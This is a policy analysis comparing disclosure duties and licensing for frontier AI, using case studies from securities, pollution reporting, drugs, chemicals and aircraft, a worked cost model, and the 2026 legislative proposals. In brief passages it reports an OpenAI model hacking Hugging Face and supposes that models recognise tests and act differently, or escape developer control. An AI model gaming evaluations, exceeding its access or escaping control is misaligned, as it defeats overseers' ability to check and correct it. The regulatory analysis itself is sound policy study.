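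The First Amendment's protection of free speech is the less predictable obstacle to licensing. In the 1990s the researcher Daniel Bernstein challenged a rule that required a licence to export his encryption software, and a district court agreed that the software was speech. As Mark and Scher read the later appeal, the judges did not extend that protection to code that only instructs a machine, and the case left no binding precedent. They conclude that the Constitution probably protects the algorithms behind a model but not its weights, which are mostly what a release licence would control.

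If a court treated releasing a model as speech, requiring a licence would be a "prior restraint", a government restriction that applies before anyone speaks. Mark and Scher expect courts to tolerate an administrative licence with enough procedural safeguards. They think a ban on publishing AI research would face a much harder test, because the government would have to show a direct, immediate and irreparable threat.

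The required safeguards could undo part of the purpose of licensing. In Freedman v. Maryland (1965), a film censorship case, the Supreme Court required the censor to decide quickly and bear the burden of proof, and it required prompt review by a court. Later cases relaxed these requirements for rules that do not depend on what a speaker says. An AI licence based on dangerous abilities might qualify for the relaxed requirements. If it did not, the government would have to prove that a model was unsafe, and a lack of evidence would again favour the developer.

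Mark and Scher consider due process, the right to fair procedures before the government takes something away, a smaller concern. They advise lawmakers to state exactly what a developer becomes entitled to and when, because a company that has received approval has a stronger claim to a hearing than one that has applied for it. They see slow administrative procedure as the largest obstacle to approval regulation. By the time an agency has proposed a safety standard, collected comments on it and defended it in court, developers may have moved on to models that the standard doesn't fit.

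## How disclosure and licensing have worked in other industries

The disclosure laws for frontier AI are new, and the American release controls of 2026 lasted only weeks, so researchers have had little chance to measure the effects of either. Other industries have had disclosure or licensing rules for decades, but governments rarely introduce such rules in a way that makes their effects easy to measure.

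### Securities

A company that sells shares knows more about its finances than the buyers do. In 1911 Kansas responded to this problem with licensing. A company had to send information to the state's bank commissioner, who could allow a sale only if he thought the security promised "a fair return". Other states copied the Kansas "blue sky law", and people came to call the official's assessment "merit review". *Measuring the Effect of Blue Sky Laws on Capital Formation* (Mahoney and Mei, 2025) points out that the early laws required companies to inform the official but not investors.

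Congress chose disclosure instead. From 1933, companies had to publish financial information when they offered new securities, and from 1934, companies listed on stock exchanges had to publish regular accounts. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) enforces both rules. States could still refuse an offering, and more than sixty years later, in 1997, about 40 of them were doing merit review, according to an SEC count that the legal scholar Campbell cites.

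#### Whether disclosure helped investors

Stigler (1964), in *Public Regulation of the Securities Markets*, compared how buyers of new shares fared before and after the federal rules. He followed the prices of industrial issues for five years, using issues worth more than $2.5 million from 1923–28 and more than $5 million from 1949–55. In the table, a score of 100 means that a share kept pace with the market.

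| Years after issue | Issued 1923–28 | Issued 1949–55 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 81.9 | 81.6 |
| 2 | 65.1 | 73.3 |
| 3 | 56.2 | 72.6 |
| 4 | 52.8 | 71.9 |
| 5 | 58.5 | 69.6 |

In both periods, buyers lost almost a fifth of their money relative to the market in the first year. The later issues did significantly better in the third and fourth years, but Stigler gave this little weight because a third of the earlier issues came out in 1928, just before the Great Depression. He concluded that, once the costs of regulation were counted, the SEC might not have saved buyers of new issues a dollar.

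The economists Irwin Friend and Edward Herman replied the same year that returns varied much less after 1933, which matters to anyone who dislikes risk. Stigler had also noticed this, but thought the most likely reason was that fewer young companies were selling shares. According to a working paper published by the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), both sides ignored disclosure rules that existed before 1933. If many companies in the earlier sample already had to disclose, comparing the two periods reveals little about the effect of disclosure.

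Returns are also an imperfect test. Investors who expect managers to take some of a company's money for themselves will pay less for its shares, and can still earn a normal return. A rule that stopped managers from doing this would raise the share price once, when investors learned of it, but later buyers would earn no more than before. Stigler's comparison could therefore have missed a real benefit.

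George Benston's *Required Disclosure and the Stock Market* (1973) examined the Securities Exchange Act of 1934 by comparing companies on the New York Stock Exchange that had already published their sales figures with companies that had not. It found no sign that the new duty had benefited investors. Sommer (1973), in *Required Disclosure in the Stock Market*, replied that Benston had drawn a broad conclusion from one exchange, a one-year period and one of the many reports that companies file. Voluntary disclosure had also left large gaps, since 38% of the companies on the exchange had not disclosed their sales and 54% had not disclosed what their goods cost to produce.

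Sommer, an SEC commissioner defending his own agency, said lawyers often saw companies abandon a questionable deal with an insider because they would have to report it. This effect is hard to test using share prices. If disclosure works mainly by deterring such deals, the reports themselves may contain little that surprises anyone.

Binz and Graham (2022), in *The Information Content of Corporate Earnings*, had better data than earlier researchers and looked only at the three days around each earnings announcement, when other news was less likely to interfere. After the 1934 law, share prices responded more strongly to earnings news. The increase was larger for companies that had previously withheld their sales figures, and also larger where the SEC enforced the law more intensively. Companies began publishing sales figures only gradually, yet investors reacted more strongly at once, so Binz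 and Graham suspect that enforcement mattered more than the sales figures. They could not measure the law's costs and do not say whether it was worthwhile overall.

The strongest evidence that investors value disclosure comes from 1964, when Congress extended disclosure rules to larger companies whose shares traded outside the exchanges. Greenstone, Oyer and Vissing-Jorgensen (2005) studied 1,196 of these companies in *Mandated Disclosure, Stock Returns, and the 1964 Securities Acts Amendments*. Between the first proposal and the law's entry into force, shares in the companies with the most new duties returned 11.5% to 22.1% more than shares in comparable listed companies, which the law did not affect. Share prices also rose by about 3.5% in the weeks around a company's announcement that it had begun to comply.

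In the following year, when there was almost no news about the law, the affected companies did no better than the others, which makes it more likely that the law caused the earlier gains. But the difference from listed companies was statistically significant only after Greenstone and colleagues adjusted for company size and similar factors. Some of the gain may also have been a transfer from managers to shareholders, which would not benefit society as a whole. And the rules don't suit every company. When similar duties reached much smaller companies in 1999, many of them left the market rather than comply.

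#### Whether merit review did better

*Minimum Quality Versus Disclosure Regulations* (Hilke 1987), an FTC staff report, compared the two remedies directly. All the share issues it studied had met the federal disclosure rules, and some had also qualified for sale in states with strict merit review. The samples included 335 issues from 1973, 331 from 1976, and a further group from 1979.

Merit review made returns about 11% less variable and lowered average returns by about 4%, though the drop in average returns was not statistically significant. States rarely agreed on which shares to keep out. Most issues failed to qualify in at least one strict state, but hardly any failed in all of them. Issues that later did well failed nearly as often as those that did badly. Some companies whose issues didn't qualify may not have applied, so the figures may partly reflect how much trouble companies expected.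 A cautious investor with only a few shares might still have preferred the states with merit review.

In the first two years of Kansas's blue sky law, the commissioner approved 49 of the 111 companies that applied. Mahoney and Mei compared Kansas with a weighted mix of similar states that did not yet have a blue sky law. By 1914 Kansas had 16% less manufacturing capital per person than the comparison predicted. Across the country, they found that blue sky laws slowed the growth of capital and led to about 2.6 more business failures a year for every 1,000 firms, compared with a usual rate of about 9.

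Their explanation is that voters blame an official when investors lose money in an approved company, but nobody notices the factory that a rejected company would have built. The evidence is mixed. An earlier study by Ashwini Agrawal found that publicly traded companies grew more under these laws. Kansas's commissioner also wanted to protect banks from competition for people's savings, so his refusals may have resulted as much from that motive as from licensing itself.

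Disclosure has a better record than licensing in securities. But the harm there is financial, falls mostly on people who chose to buy, and can be limited by holding many different shares, none of which is true of the harm from an engineered virus.

### Toxic releases

Before the late 1980s, Americans who lived near a factory had no practical way to learn which toxic chemicals it released. A 1986 law created the Toxics Release Inventory. Manufacturing plants that exceed certain thresholds must report their releases of listed chemicals each year, and the EPA publishes the figures. The law set no limit on releases, so a plant could report a huge quantity and still comply with it.

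Reported releases fell by about 40% between 1988 and 1999. James Hamilton's *Pollution as News* (1995) found that companies in the inventory lost an average of $4.1 million in market value on the day in June 1989 when the EPA first published the data. Shameek Konar and Mark Cohen's *Information as Regulation* (1997) found that the 40 companies whose share prices had fallen most later cut their emissions more than others in their industries.

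Journalists probably did much to publicize the figures. In *Press and Leaks*, Campa (2012) used data on 25,523 plants and found that newspapers reported more on a plant's emissions when more newspapers operated nearby. After the EPA expanded the inventory in 1998, news coverage lowered home prices only within about half a mile of the largest polluters.

It is less certain how far releases really fell. Plants can often estimate their releases instead of measuring them, so a plant can report a reduction just by changing its estimation method. In *Assessing the Accuracy of Self-Reported Data* (2006), Scott de Marchi and James Hamilton compared companies' reports with readings from the EPA's air monitors, which did not always show the large reductions that companies had reported. The reported figures for lead and nitric acid also had an unusual pattern of first digits, which can be a sign that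 people have made numbers up.

The cause is uncertain as well. No national record of these releases existed before the inventory, so nobody can say whether they were already falling. Congress tightened the law on air pollution in 1990, so some plants would have reduced their emissions anyway. In *Public Disclosure of Private Information as a Tool for Regulating Environmental Emissions*, Bui describes as a common belief the idea that disclosure caused the reductions, and notes that the research was mainly on share prices. A falling share price gives a company a reason to pollute less, but doesn't show that the company did so.

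The inventory probably led some companies to pollute less, though perhaps by much less than 40%. Its simple unit, pounds released, lets anyone compare two plants. The comparison can still mislead, because a pound of one chemical may do far more harm than a pound of another.

### Medicines

From 1938, American drug makers had to send the FDA evidence that a new drug was safe. The application normally took effect after 60 days unless the agency objected, so an overworked official could let a drug onto the market by doing nothing, much as if the agency simply had the power to block drugs.

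Congress changed the rules for approving drugs in 1962, after the sedative thalidomide had caused severe birth defects in thousands of babies, mostly outside the United States. The change moved the burden of proof to manufacturers, who now had to show that a drug was effective as well as safe, using "adequate and well-controlled" studies, and wait for the FDA's permission before selling it.

#### What the trials revealed

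The law also covered drugs that the FDA had allowed onto the market since 1938. With help from the National Academy of Sciences, the agency reviewed the evidence on whether they worked. By 1984 it had dealt with most of the 3,443 products, finding 2,225 effective and 1,051 not effective. A product could fail because its maker lacked good evidence, so some of the 1,051 may have helped patients, but doctors had been prescribing them for years without good grounds for thinking so. In many cases the makers probably didn't know whether their drugs worked either, so a duty to disclose existing studies would not have settled the question.

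The FDA also learned facts that companies kept from everyone else. In *Selective Publication of Antidepressant Trials and Its Influence on Apparent Efficacy* (2008), Erick Turner and colleagues compared the FDA's records of 74 trials with what medical journals published. The FDA judged 38 of the trials positive, and all but one were published. Of the other 36, only three were published as clearly unfavourable, 11 were published in a form that made them look positive, and 22 were not published.

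A doctor who read only the journals would have thought that 94% of the trials had succeeded, whereas the FDA counted 51%. The FDA had the complete set because companies had to register trials with it in advance to use them in an application. This is a strong point in favour of licensing, but it also shows that licensing can inform the regulator while leaving the public badly misinformed.

#### What the requirement cost

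Sam Peltzman's *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation* (1973) remains the best-known criticism of the 1962 law. He counted about 40 new drugs a year before the law and about 16 a year after it. He used the size of the drug market to predict how many would have appeared without the law, and attributed the whole decline to it. He also found little evidence that the share of new drugs that were ineffective had fallen. He estimated that the law hurt patients as much as a 5% to 10% tax on their medicines would have.

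One reply is that counting drugs gives a breakthrough and a useless pill the same weight. The FDA's review suggests that many drugs that entered the market before 1962 would have been no great loss. Peltzman's view that doctors and patients would soon have abandoned drugs that didn't work seems optimistic, given how long some of the 1,051 products had been on sale.

Another possible explanation is that drug research was becoming less productive everywhere. In *Estimating the Effects of Regulation on Innovation* (1978), Henry Grabowski, John Vernon and Lacy Glenn Thomas compared the United States with Britain, which did not yet require proof of efficacy. During the 1960s, the number of new drugs per dollar of research fell about sixfold in the United States and about threefold in Britain. If the American figure would otherwise have fallen only as much as Britain's, American regulation roughly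 halved it. That is still a large effect, though much smaller than Peltzman's method implies.

The delay also depends on how many reviewers the agency has. In 1992 Congress let the FDA charge companies fees and use the money to hire reviewers, and reviews became much faster. Critics worry that the fees make the agency too eager to please the companies that pay them.

### Chemicals

The United States and Europe took different approaches to chemicals whose effects nobody had studied. The original US Toxic Substances Control Act of 1976 let tens of thousands of existing chemicals stay on the market without new tests. A company with a new chemical had to notify the EPA 90 days before making it, but didn't have to test it first.

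The EPA could order tests on a chemical only after showing that the chemical might pose an unreasonable risk, or that companies made it in large quantities and many people or much of the environment might be exposed to it. For a chemical that companies made in small amounts, the agency therefore needed some evidence of danger before it could require tests. It also had to write a formal rule each time, which could take years.

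The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, reported in *Chemical Regulation* (2005) that since 1979 the EPA had required tests on fewer than 200 of the 62,000 chemicals on the market when its reviews began. About 85% of companies' notices for new chemicals contained no health or safety data. Companies had to report studies that revealed a substantial risk, which gave them another reason not to do studies.

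The chemical industry answered that the EPA could screen new chemicals by comparing their structures with those of known ones, and that companies would supply data without a legal order. In 1998 the industry joined a voluntary programme that eventually covered more than 2,200 widely used chemicals. The programme produced far more information than the EPA's orders had, but it asked only for basic data, and companies could decline to take part.

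Information alone was not enough to secure a broad ban on asbestos. Its dangers were well known, and the EPA spent ten years working on a ban on most uses. In 1991 a federal court overturned most of the ban, partly because the agency had not shown that it had chosen the least burdensome way to reduce the risk. An agency that expects to lose in court has little reason to study the next chemical, as Stephenson's model of enactment costs would predict.

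#### Europe's "no data, no market"

The EU's REACH regulation, in force since 2007, shifted the burden of producing safety data from regulators to companies. A company that makes or imports at least a tonne of a chemical a year must register it and supply data on its properties and safe use, with more data required for larger quantities. The regulation's term for this principle is "no data, no market". By the last main deadline in 2018, companies had registered more than 21,000 substances.

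REACH, the EU's chemicals regulation, stops short of licensing for most chemicals. The European Chemicals Agency checks that a company's file is complete, but doesn't have to judge the chemical safe before the company sells it. Only certain especially dangerous substances need permission for each use. Regulators therefore get data from companies without having to approve thousands of products, which no agency could do quickly.

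The weakness is the quality of the data. The agency originally had to examine only 5% of files in depth. The European Commission's 2018 review of REACH identified inadequate files as a major problem. A company could fill in every section with poor studies, or argue that data on a similar chemical would do, and keep selling its chemical while the agency worked through the files. The EU later raised the minimum to 20%. Industry groups objected to the cost for small companies, and animal welfare groups to the extra tests on animals.

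Nobody has a good measure of how much illness REACH has prevented, because people encounter hundreds of chemicals, which may cause disease decades after exposure. REACH's clear achievement so far is that companies produced data they had not produced, or at least not shared, under the old rules.

#### The American reform of 2016

Congress rewrote the American law in 2016. The EPA can now order tests without first showing that a chemical may be dangerous, and no longer has to choose the least burdensome restriction. It must also rule on the safety of each new chemical before the company can make it, so the 90-day notice now works much like a licence.

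The EPA was not ready for the extra work. A GAO report published in early 2023 found that since 2017 the agency had typically finished fewer than 10% of its new chemical reviews within 90 days. Manufacturers complained that safer new chemicals were waiting while older, more harmful ones stayed on sale. But the reform also allowed the EPA to finally ban chrysotile, the only type of asbestos that companies still imported into the United States, in March 2024.

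### Aircraft

An airline may not carry passengers in a new type of aircraft until a regulator has approved the design. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) approved the Boeing 737 MAX in March 2017. One crashed in Indonesia in October 2018 and another in Ethiopia in March 2019, killing 346 people in all. Both times, wrong readings from a single sensor triggered software called MCAS, which repeatedly pushed the aircraft's nose down.

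The FAA had let Boeing employees do much of the checking on its behalf. It has long delegated such work, with encouragement from Congress, because it has too few engineers to examine every part of an airliner. These employees were supposed to represent the FAA, but Boeing paid them. In a 2016 company survey, 39% of respondents said they had experienced undue pressure, according to the 2020 final report of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure.

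#### What did not reach the regulator

During development, Boeing made MCAS much more powerful and extended it to lower speeds. The Transportation Department's inspector general reported in 2020 that key FAA engineers did not know about the change. Some FAA test pilots knew, but the agency had no reliable way to pass this information to the people who needed it. An international panel of aviation authorities concluded in 2019 that Boeing had spread its description of MCAS across so many documents that the FAA could not properly assess the system.

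In a 2012 simulator test, a Boeing pilot took more than ten seconds to respond when the software misfired, and called the result catastrophic. Boeing's safety analysis assumed that pilots would respond within four seconds. The House committee found that several of the Boeing employees who represented the FAA knew about the test, but found no evidence that anyone told the agency.

Boeing had a financial reason to conceal MCAS because it had promised Southwest Airlines a discount of $1 million per aircraft if pilots needed simulator training to fly the MAX. In a 2021 agreement with the Justice Department, Boeing admitted that two of its technical pilots had deceived the FAA group that decided what training pilots needed. Pilots' manuals did not mention the system. A jury later acquitted one of the two technical pilots of fraud.

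The licence may have made some of this worse. Boeing sought approval for the MAX as a new version of an aircraft that the FAA had first approved in 1967, so it gained by presenting each change as minor. An AI developer would have the same temptation if an updated model needed less review than a new one.

#### What the regulator knew and did not use

Lack of information only partly explains the FAA's handling of the 737 MAX. After the first crash, the FAA estimated that without a fix the MAX might suffer about 15 more fatal crashes over the life of the fleet. It warned pilots and let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on the software. The second crash came about three months after that estimate. The FAA grounded the MAX only after China, the EU and others had done so.

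A committee appointed by the transportation secretary defended delegation in January 2020, reporting that the certification system was effective and that delegation was an essential part of it. The very low accident rate of modern airliners, most of which had gone through the same system, is good evidence that licensing with delegated checks can work, but weaker evidence about what happens when a manufacturer is in a hurry and has something to hide.

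In December 2020, Congress decided that aircraft licensing, then almost a century old, still needed a disclosure duty. Manufacturers must now tell the FAA about safety-critical systems, including any that can move the controls without a command from the pilot. Congress kept delegation, so company employees can still act for the FAA, but the FAA must approve them, and companies face penalties for putting pressure on them.

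### When each remedy worked

Four conditions go a long way towards explaining these results, and frontier AI meets most of them only in part.

| Condition | Disclosure | Licensing | Frontier AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measurable outcomes | Readers can compare companies | Officials can set a standard to pass | Partly met |
| An audience able to act | Investors, neighbours or officials can respond | The agency can refuse and is willing to | Met in the EU, barely in California |
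| Repeated products | Companies have a reputation to protect | Officials learn from earlier decisions | Partly met |
| Reversible harm | People can correct a mistake after they learn of it | Less necessary, because the check comes first | Not met for the worst risks |

The public could compare share prices and pounds of chemicals, and the FDA could use controlled trials to test fairly whether a drug worked. Kansas's commissioner had no comparable way to tell in advance which companies would succeed, and the states that later adopted merit review often disagreed with each other. Licensing frontier AI would be closer to drug approval if regulators tested whether a model can help a beginner make a known pathogen, and closer to merit review if they judged whether the model is safe in general. Even the narrower question is hard to answer when models can recognise that they are being tested.

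Investors could sell their shares in a polluting company the same day. The people most at risk from a frontier model may not be its customers and have nothing to sell. They depend on officials, who have far more power in the EU than in California. The FAA's conduct after the first crash shows that officials with legal power may not use it, especially against a company whose product an entire industry relies on.

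Polluters report every year, and drug companies bring one product after another to the FDA, so both have reason to protect their reputations with officials. Frontier developers also release models often. But officials have only a few developers to learn from, and their experience goes out of date faster than it would with drugs or aircraft because each generation of models can do things the last could not. Repeated review works better for updates to the same model, provided that the developer doesn't decide alone which changes are minor.

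The choice between disclosure and licensing depends most on whether the harm can be reversed. A misled investor loses money, and the next investor can read about it. The FAA could ground the Boeing 737 MAX, but only after hundreds of people had died. A developer can correct many ordinary harms by switching off its model, but nobody can recall downloaded weights or a virus that has begun to spread. A disclosure rule that depends on the public's reaction would work too late to prevent such harms.

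The cases also suggest a fifth condition, that someone other than the company must check the facts. The FDA could compare an application with its list of registered trials, and the EPA's monitors exposed doubtful figures in the Toxics Release Inventory. But the European Chemicals Agency examined few of its files, and the FAA relied on Boeing's staff. Frontier AI meets this condition only where a developer allows outside testing or a law gives officials the right to test.

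## Comparing the two remedies and the designs that combine them

People disagree mainly about whether disclosure duties or licensing should come first. Few argue that governments should rely on only one of them permanently. The case for starting with either depends on several premises, any of which could be false.

### The case for disclosure first

1. Officials know too little about frontier models to judge reliably which ones are safe.
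2. Using disclosed information takes less expertise than judging licence applications.
3. Officials will learn enough from disclosure to write better rules later.
4. Until then, somebody will be able to act on a serious warning in time.

Officials know too little to judge the safety of frontier models in general. Khan (2026), in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, a critique of an OpenAI proposal with the same title, points out that there are no agreed methods for measuring loss of control or recursive self-improvement, in which AI speeds up the development of its own successors. Officials can better judge some narrower dangers, since government testers in Britain and the United States have repeatedly found ways around developers' safeguards.

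Disclosure is less demanding for officials than licensing, mainly because their mistakes do less damage. The evidence is just as hard to interpret under both, as METR's criticism of Anthropic's staff survey showed.

How much officials will learn depends on what developers have to report. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) say in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* that helping the public and policymakers understand the risks is arguably the chief task of frontier AI regulation for now. Deciding what must be reported can be slow. Khan notes that four years after Congress passed a 2022 law on reporting cyber incidents, the United States still had no settled definition of a reportable incident. Developers also can't report what they haven't noticed. Ten members of Congress wrote in a letter that OpenAI had been unaware for roughly a week that its model had hacked Hugging Face, according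 to FedScoop's *Bipartisan coalition calls on House leaders to advance AI guardrails*.

The argument is weakest on whether regulators can act in time. California's officials cannot stop a release, and the European Commission, which can, was still gathering facts four months after the Hugging Face attack. A slow response may be good enough if a model gives bad financial advice, but not if it helps someone make a virus.

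### The case for licensing first

1. Some frontier models could cause severe harm that nobody can undo.
2. Officials who learned of the danger after release would often be too late.
3. Developers will produce better evidence if they cannot release a model without it.
4. Officials can tell dangerous models from safe ones often enough to justify the delays and the wrong refusals.
5. Officials will refuse dangerous models, and will not abuse the power to refuse.

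Irreversible harm is so far a prediction, since the known breaches of 2026 did limited direct damage. Anthropic (2026) considers severe harm from biological weapons, hacking, loss of control and automated AI research plausible in the near term. Anthropic knows its own models well, but it benefits from a reputation for taking such risks seriously.

Officials are most likely to be too late when people have already downloaded a model's weights. A release licence would also come too late to prevent harm during training or internal use.

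The claim about better evidence is well supported in medicine, where drug makers ran trials that they probably would not have run otherwise. But the claim assumes that developers know what evidence officials want, and they did not know this under the American release controls of 2026.

There is hardly any evidence on how well officials can tell dangerous models from safe ones. An agency could discover some wrong approvals when approved models caused harm, but it would seldom discover wrong refusals, because nobody would see how the refused models would have behaved. It is also uncertain whether officials would refuse a model they thought dangerous. For example, the FAA could have grounded the Boeing 737 MAX after the first crash but did not.

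Licensing requires an informed regulator, while disclosure requires someone able to act on what developers disclose. Governments differ in which of these they lack. Britain has skilled testers but no legal right to examine a model, so it would probably gain most from new powers. The EU has strong legal powers but is still building the capacity to use them, so it would probably gain most from more engineers.

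### A worked comparison

An example with invented numbers shows how good a regulator must be for licensing to be worthwhile. Suppose a new model has a 2% chance of being dangerous, and a dangerous model would cause harm of 1,000. If the regulator does nothing, the average harm is 0.02 × 1,000, or 20.

A disclosure duty costs 0.5 in paperwork and averts a quarter of the harm, because some developers fix problems they would have to report and some officials act on what they read. Licensing costs 2 in delay for every model. It also costs 30 each time officials wrongly block a safe model, since the public loses the model's benefits. The costs are:

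Disclosure = c + (1 − r)pH

Licensing = L + (1 − d)pH + f(1 − p)B

Here p is the chance that the model is dangerous, and H is the harm it would then do. For disclosure, c is the cost of reporting and r is the share of harm reporting averts. For licensing, L is the cost of delay, d is the share of dangerous models officials catch, f is the share of safe models they wrongly block, and B is the cost of each wrong block.

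| Policy | Paperwork or delay | Remaining harm | Safe models blocked | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doing nothing | 0 | 20 | 0 | 20 |
| Disclosure | 0.5 | 15 | 0 | 15.5 |
| Licensing: catches 60%, wrongly blocks 10% | 2 | 8 | 2.9 | 12.9 |
| Licensing: catches 20%, wrongly blocks 30% | 2 | 16 | 8.8 | 26.8 |

Competent licensing is the cheapest policy here, and incompetent licensing is worse than doing nothing. The incompetent reviewers also catch fewer dangerous models than random selection would, since refusing 30% of models at random would catch 30% of the dangerous ones on average. Reviewers could do worse than chance in practice if developers with something to hide wrote better applications, or if the most dangerous models were the best at recognising tests.

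Licensing costs less than disclosure when:

d > r + [L − c + f(1 − p)B] / pH

With 10% false alarms, the right-hand side is 0.25 + (1.5 + 2.94)/20, or about 0.47. Officials therefore have to catch about 47% of dangerous models for licensing to beat disclosure. With 30% false alarms, they would have to catch about 77%.

#### What changes the result

The next table changes one assumption at a time. The licensing column is still based on competent reviewers, who catch 60% of dangerous models and wrongly block 10% of safe ones.

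| Assumption | Cost of disclosure | Cost of licensing | Catch rate above which licensing is cheaper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original numbers | 15.5 | 12.9 | 47% |
| Harm is 10,000 instead of 1,000 | 150.5 | 84.9 | 27% |
| Disclosure averts only 5% of the harm | 19.5 | 12.9 | 27% |
| Review is slower, and delay costs 8 | 15.5 | 18.9 | 77% |
| Better reporting averts half the harm | 10.5 | 12.9 | 72% |

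Irreversible harm can favour licensing in two ways. The harm is larger because it continues, and disclosure averts less of it because officials can't correct a mistake after release. If both apply, licensing does better than disclosure once officials catch about 7% of dangerous models, which even the incompetent reviewers would exceed.

However, incompetent reviewers look good in this case simply because they keep some models off the market, which isn't really an argument for review. With harm of 10,000, the loss from refusing every model would be only 29.4, far less than under licensing or disclosure. Anyone who believes the expected harm is this high should openly support a ban until better tests exist.

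Slower review weakens the case for licensing. Licensing with competent reviewers is no longer better than disclosure once the loss from delay exceeds about 4.6. An agency that takes longer over difficult applications would therefore have to catch more of the dangerous models to justify the delay.

The best remedy also depends on how likely a model is to be dangerous. With the original costs and competent reviewers, disclosure is worth having once that chance exceeds 0.2%, and licensing becomes cheaper than disclosure at about 1.3%. Above about 5.9%, refusing all such models would be cheaper still. This supports a tiered system that leaves most models alone and reserves licensing for a few, provided that officials can tell which tier a model belongs to.

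#### Reviewing only the worrying models

Officials could also use disclosure to decide which models to review. Suppose every developer files a report, and the reports flag 70% of dangerous models and 10% of safe ones. Competent officials review only the flagged models, and disclosure still averts a quarter of the harm from the dangerous models that get through. The total cost is 9.7, compared with 11.4 if officials required reports and reviewed every model.

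The combination saves money because 90% of safe models avoid both the delay and the risk of a wrong refusal. But if the reports raised concerns about only 30% of dangerous models, the cost would rise to 13.3, and reviewing every model would be better. The two approaches cost the same when the reports raise concerns about roughly half of the dangerous models. A system that combines disclosure with a power to block therefore needs a way to catch developers whose reports are incomplete. The proposals of 2026 differ most in who would do that checking and what would happen next.

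### Anthropic's framework and its draft bill

Anthropic endorsed California's disclosure law in 2025. By June 2026, its *Policy on the AI Exponential* concluded that AI was advancing so fast that "transparency alone is no longer sufficient". That month, the company published a framework for rules on biological weapons, hacking, loss of control and automated AI research.

The rules would apply to companies that train models with more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of California's threshold, and either earn more than $500 million a year from AI or spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development. These companies would test their models and publish a risk report at least every six months. They would also regularly engage an independent evaluator, who would see the unredacted report, use the company's most capable models and publish a review. The review would cover whether the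 company's redactions were appropriate, a check that California and New York don't provide.

A government agency could act if the documents were missing, if the evaluator was unqualified or lacked time or access, or if the company or the evaluator found a significant risk of catastrophe. It could seek fines, stop the company from releasing more models until it fixed the problem, or, in extreme cases, restrict models already in use.

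This is a power to block rather than a licensing requirement, because a developer needs no permission to release a model. But it resembles licensing in that missing evidence would be enough reason to stop the company's next release. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) describes Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, as wanting an equivalent of the FAA that could block releases from the first day. The framework is more flexible than that comparison implies, because it offers several enforcement options and suggests that governments could begin with a lighter one.

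Under one option, the agency could act only on the listed violations, not on its own assessment of a model's risk. That would limit abuse and reduce the expertise the agency needs. But if government testers found a danger that a qualified evaluator had missed, the agency might be unable to act, which would in effect leave the most important judgment to the evaluator.

Developers would then have a reason to choose lenient evaluators. Anthropic calls this "evaluator shopping" and suggests that government could rate evaluators and assign highly rated ones to developers at random. It also suggests paying them from a common industry fund.

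#### The draft of October 2026

On October 16 Politico published a draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. Under the bill, the government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of causing more than $1 billion in damage. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control, according to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*. Only the Commerce Department could suspend a model, and to do so it would have to persuade a federal judge in Washington, D.C.

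Evaluators would register with the department and report an imminent risk within 72 hours of finishing their assessment. Developers could pay them as long as the payment did not depend on the result. This rule leaves a problem, because an evaluator may still want the developer to hire it again.

*Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that safety advocates objected strongly to the draft. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI said that without licensing, evaluators would compete to offer the least demanding checks at the lowest price. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, said the draft made him "viscerally angry". Critics also thought it would make a dangerous model harder to stop. But Bullock also said on X that the proposal was "pretty reasonable" and more than other leading developers had done.

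Anthropic said the draft bill represented its June framework, according to The Business Times' *Anthropic pitches AI safety bill to lawmakers*, but the two differ on some important points. In June the company suggested exploring licences for evaluators, while the bill would let evaluators certify themselves. Anthropic had also wanted states to keep their powers unless Congress passed a law at least as strong as the framework, but the bill would override some state laws on disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reports. Anthropic called the bill's wording on state laws "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite it.

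Anthropic has an interest in these limits because the Pentagon had banned it in February and the Commerce Department had forced it to withdraw two models in June. A rule that made Commerce go to court and kept every other agency out would protect Anthropic and its competitors from similar orders. A company can have good reasons for wanting a judge involved, but Anthropic's interest helps explain why the draft took more care to prevent wrong refusals than wrong releases.

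### The FRONTIER Act

Critics compared Anthropic's draft with the FRONTIER Act, which Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced in July. According to *Congress moves at tech pace*, a 2026 analysis cross-posted from the Canary Institute's blog, the bill would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend a model's development, release or internal use after making a written finding of imminent catastrophic risk. A provisional order would last 45 days and a final one 90 days, and the government would have to prove its case at an expedited hearing.

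Under the FRONTIER Act, the model would stay off while the developer challenged the order, so if a hearing took three weeks, the developer would bear the loss for that time. Under Anthropic's draft, the model would stay available until a judge agreed to stop it, so the public would bear the risk during those weeks.

The very largest developers, about five companies, would have to hire a government-licensed verification organisation. The verifier could see unredacted records at any time and would have to refer an imminent catastrophic risk to the Secretary within 72 hours, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *FRONTIER Act section by section* (2026). This would give the Secretary a source of information other than the developer.

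Fathom, an organisation that promotes independent verification, welcomed the bill. Its chief executive, Andrew Freedman, said a competitive market of accountable verifiers would work better than fixed rules because AI is hard to measure and changes faster than the law. Competition could improve the tests if verifiers lost their licences for missing dangers, but it could make the tests easier to pass if verifiers only had to please developers.

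The verifiers' standard may also be too loose. An earlier draft asked whether a developer had reduced catastrophic risk to an "acceptable" level, meaning that the model's expected benefits outweighed the risk. Under that test, two honest verifiers could reach opposite conclusions about the same model because one expected it to cure more diseases. *The best AI bill Congress hasn't introduced yet* warns that such assessments tend to become box-ticking unless the law sets a minimum.

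The bill would give the Secretary more power to act than to gather information. *Congress moves at tech pace* found that the bill includes no power to demand documents or issue subpoenas, no protection for whistleblowers and no money for the new office. At companies below the top five, nobody would have a duty to pass a warning to the Secretary. A poorly informed Secretary would probably either leave the power to act unused or use it on weak evidence.

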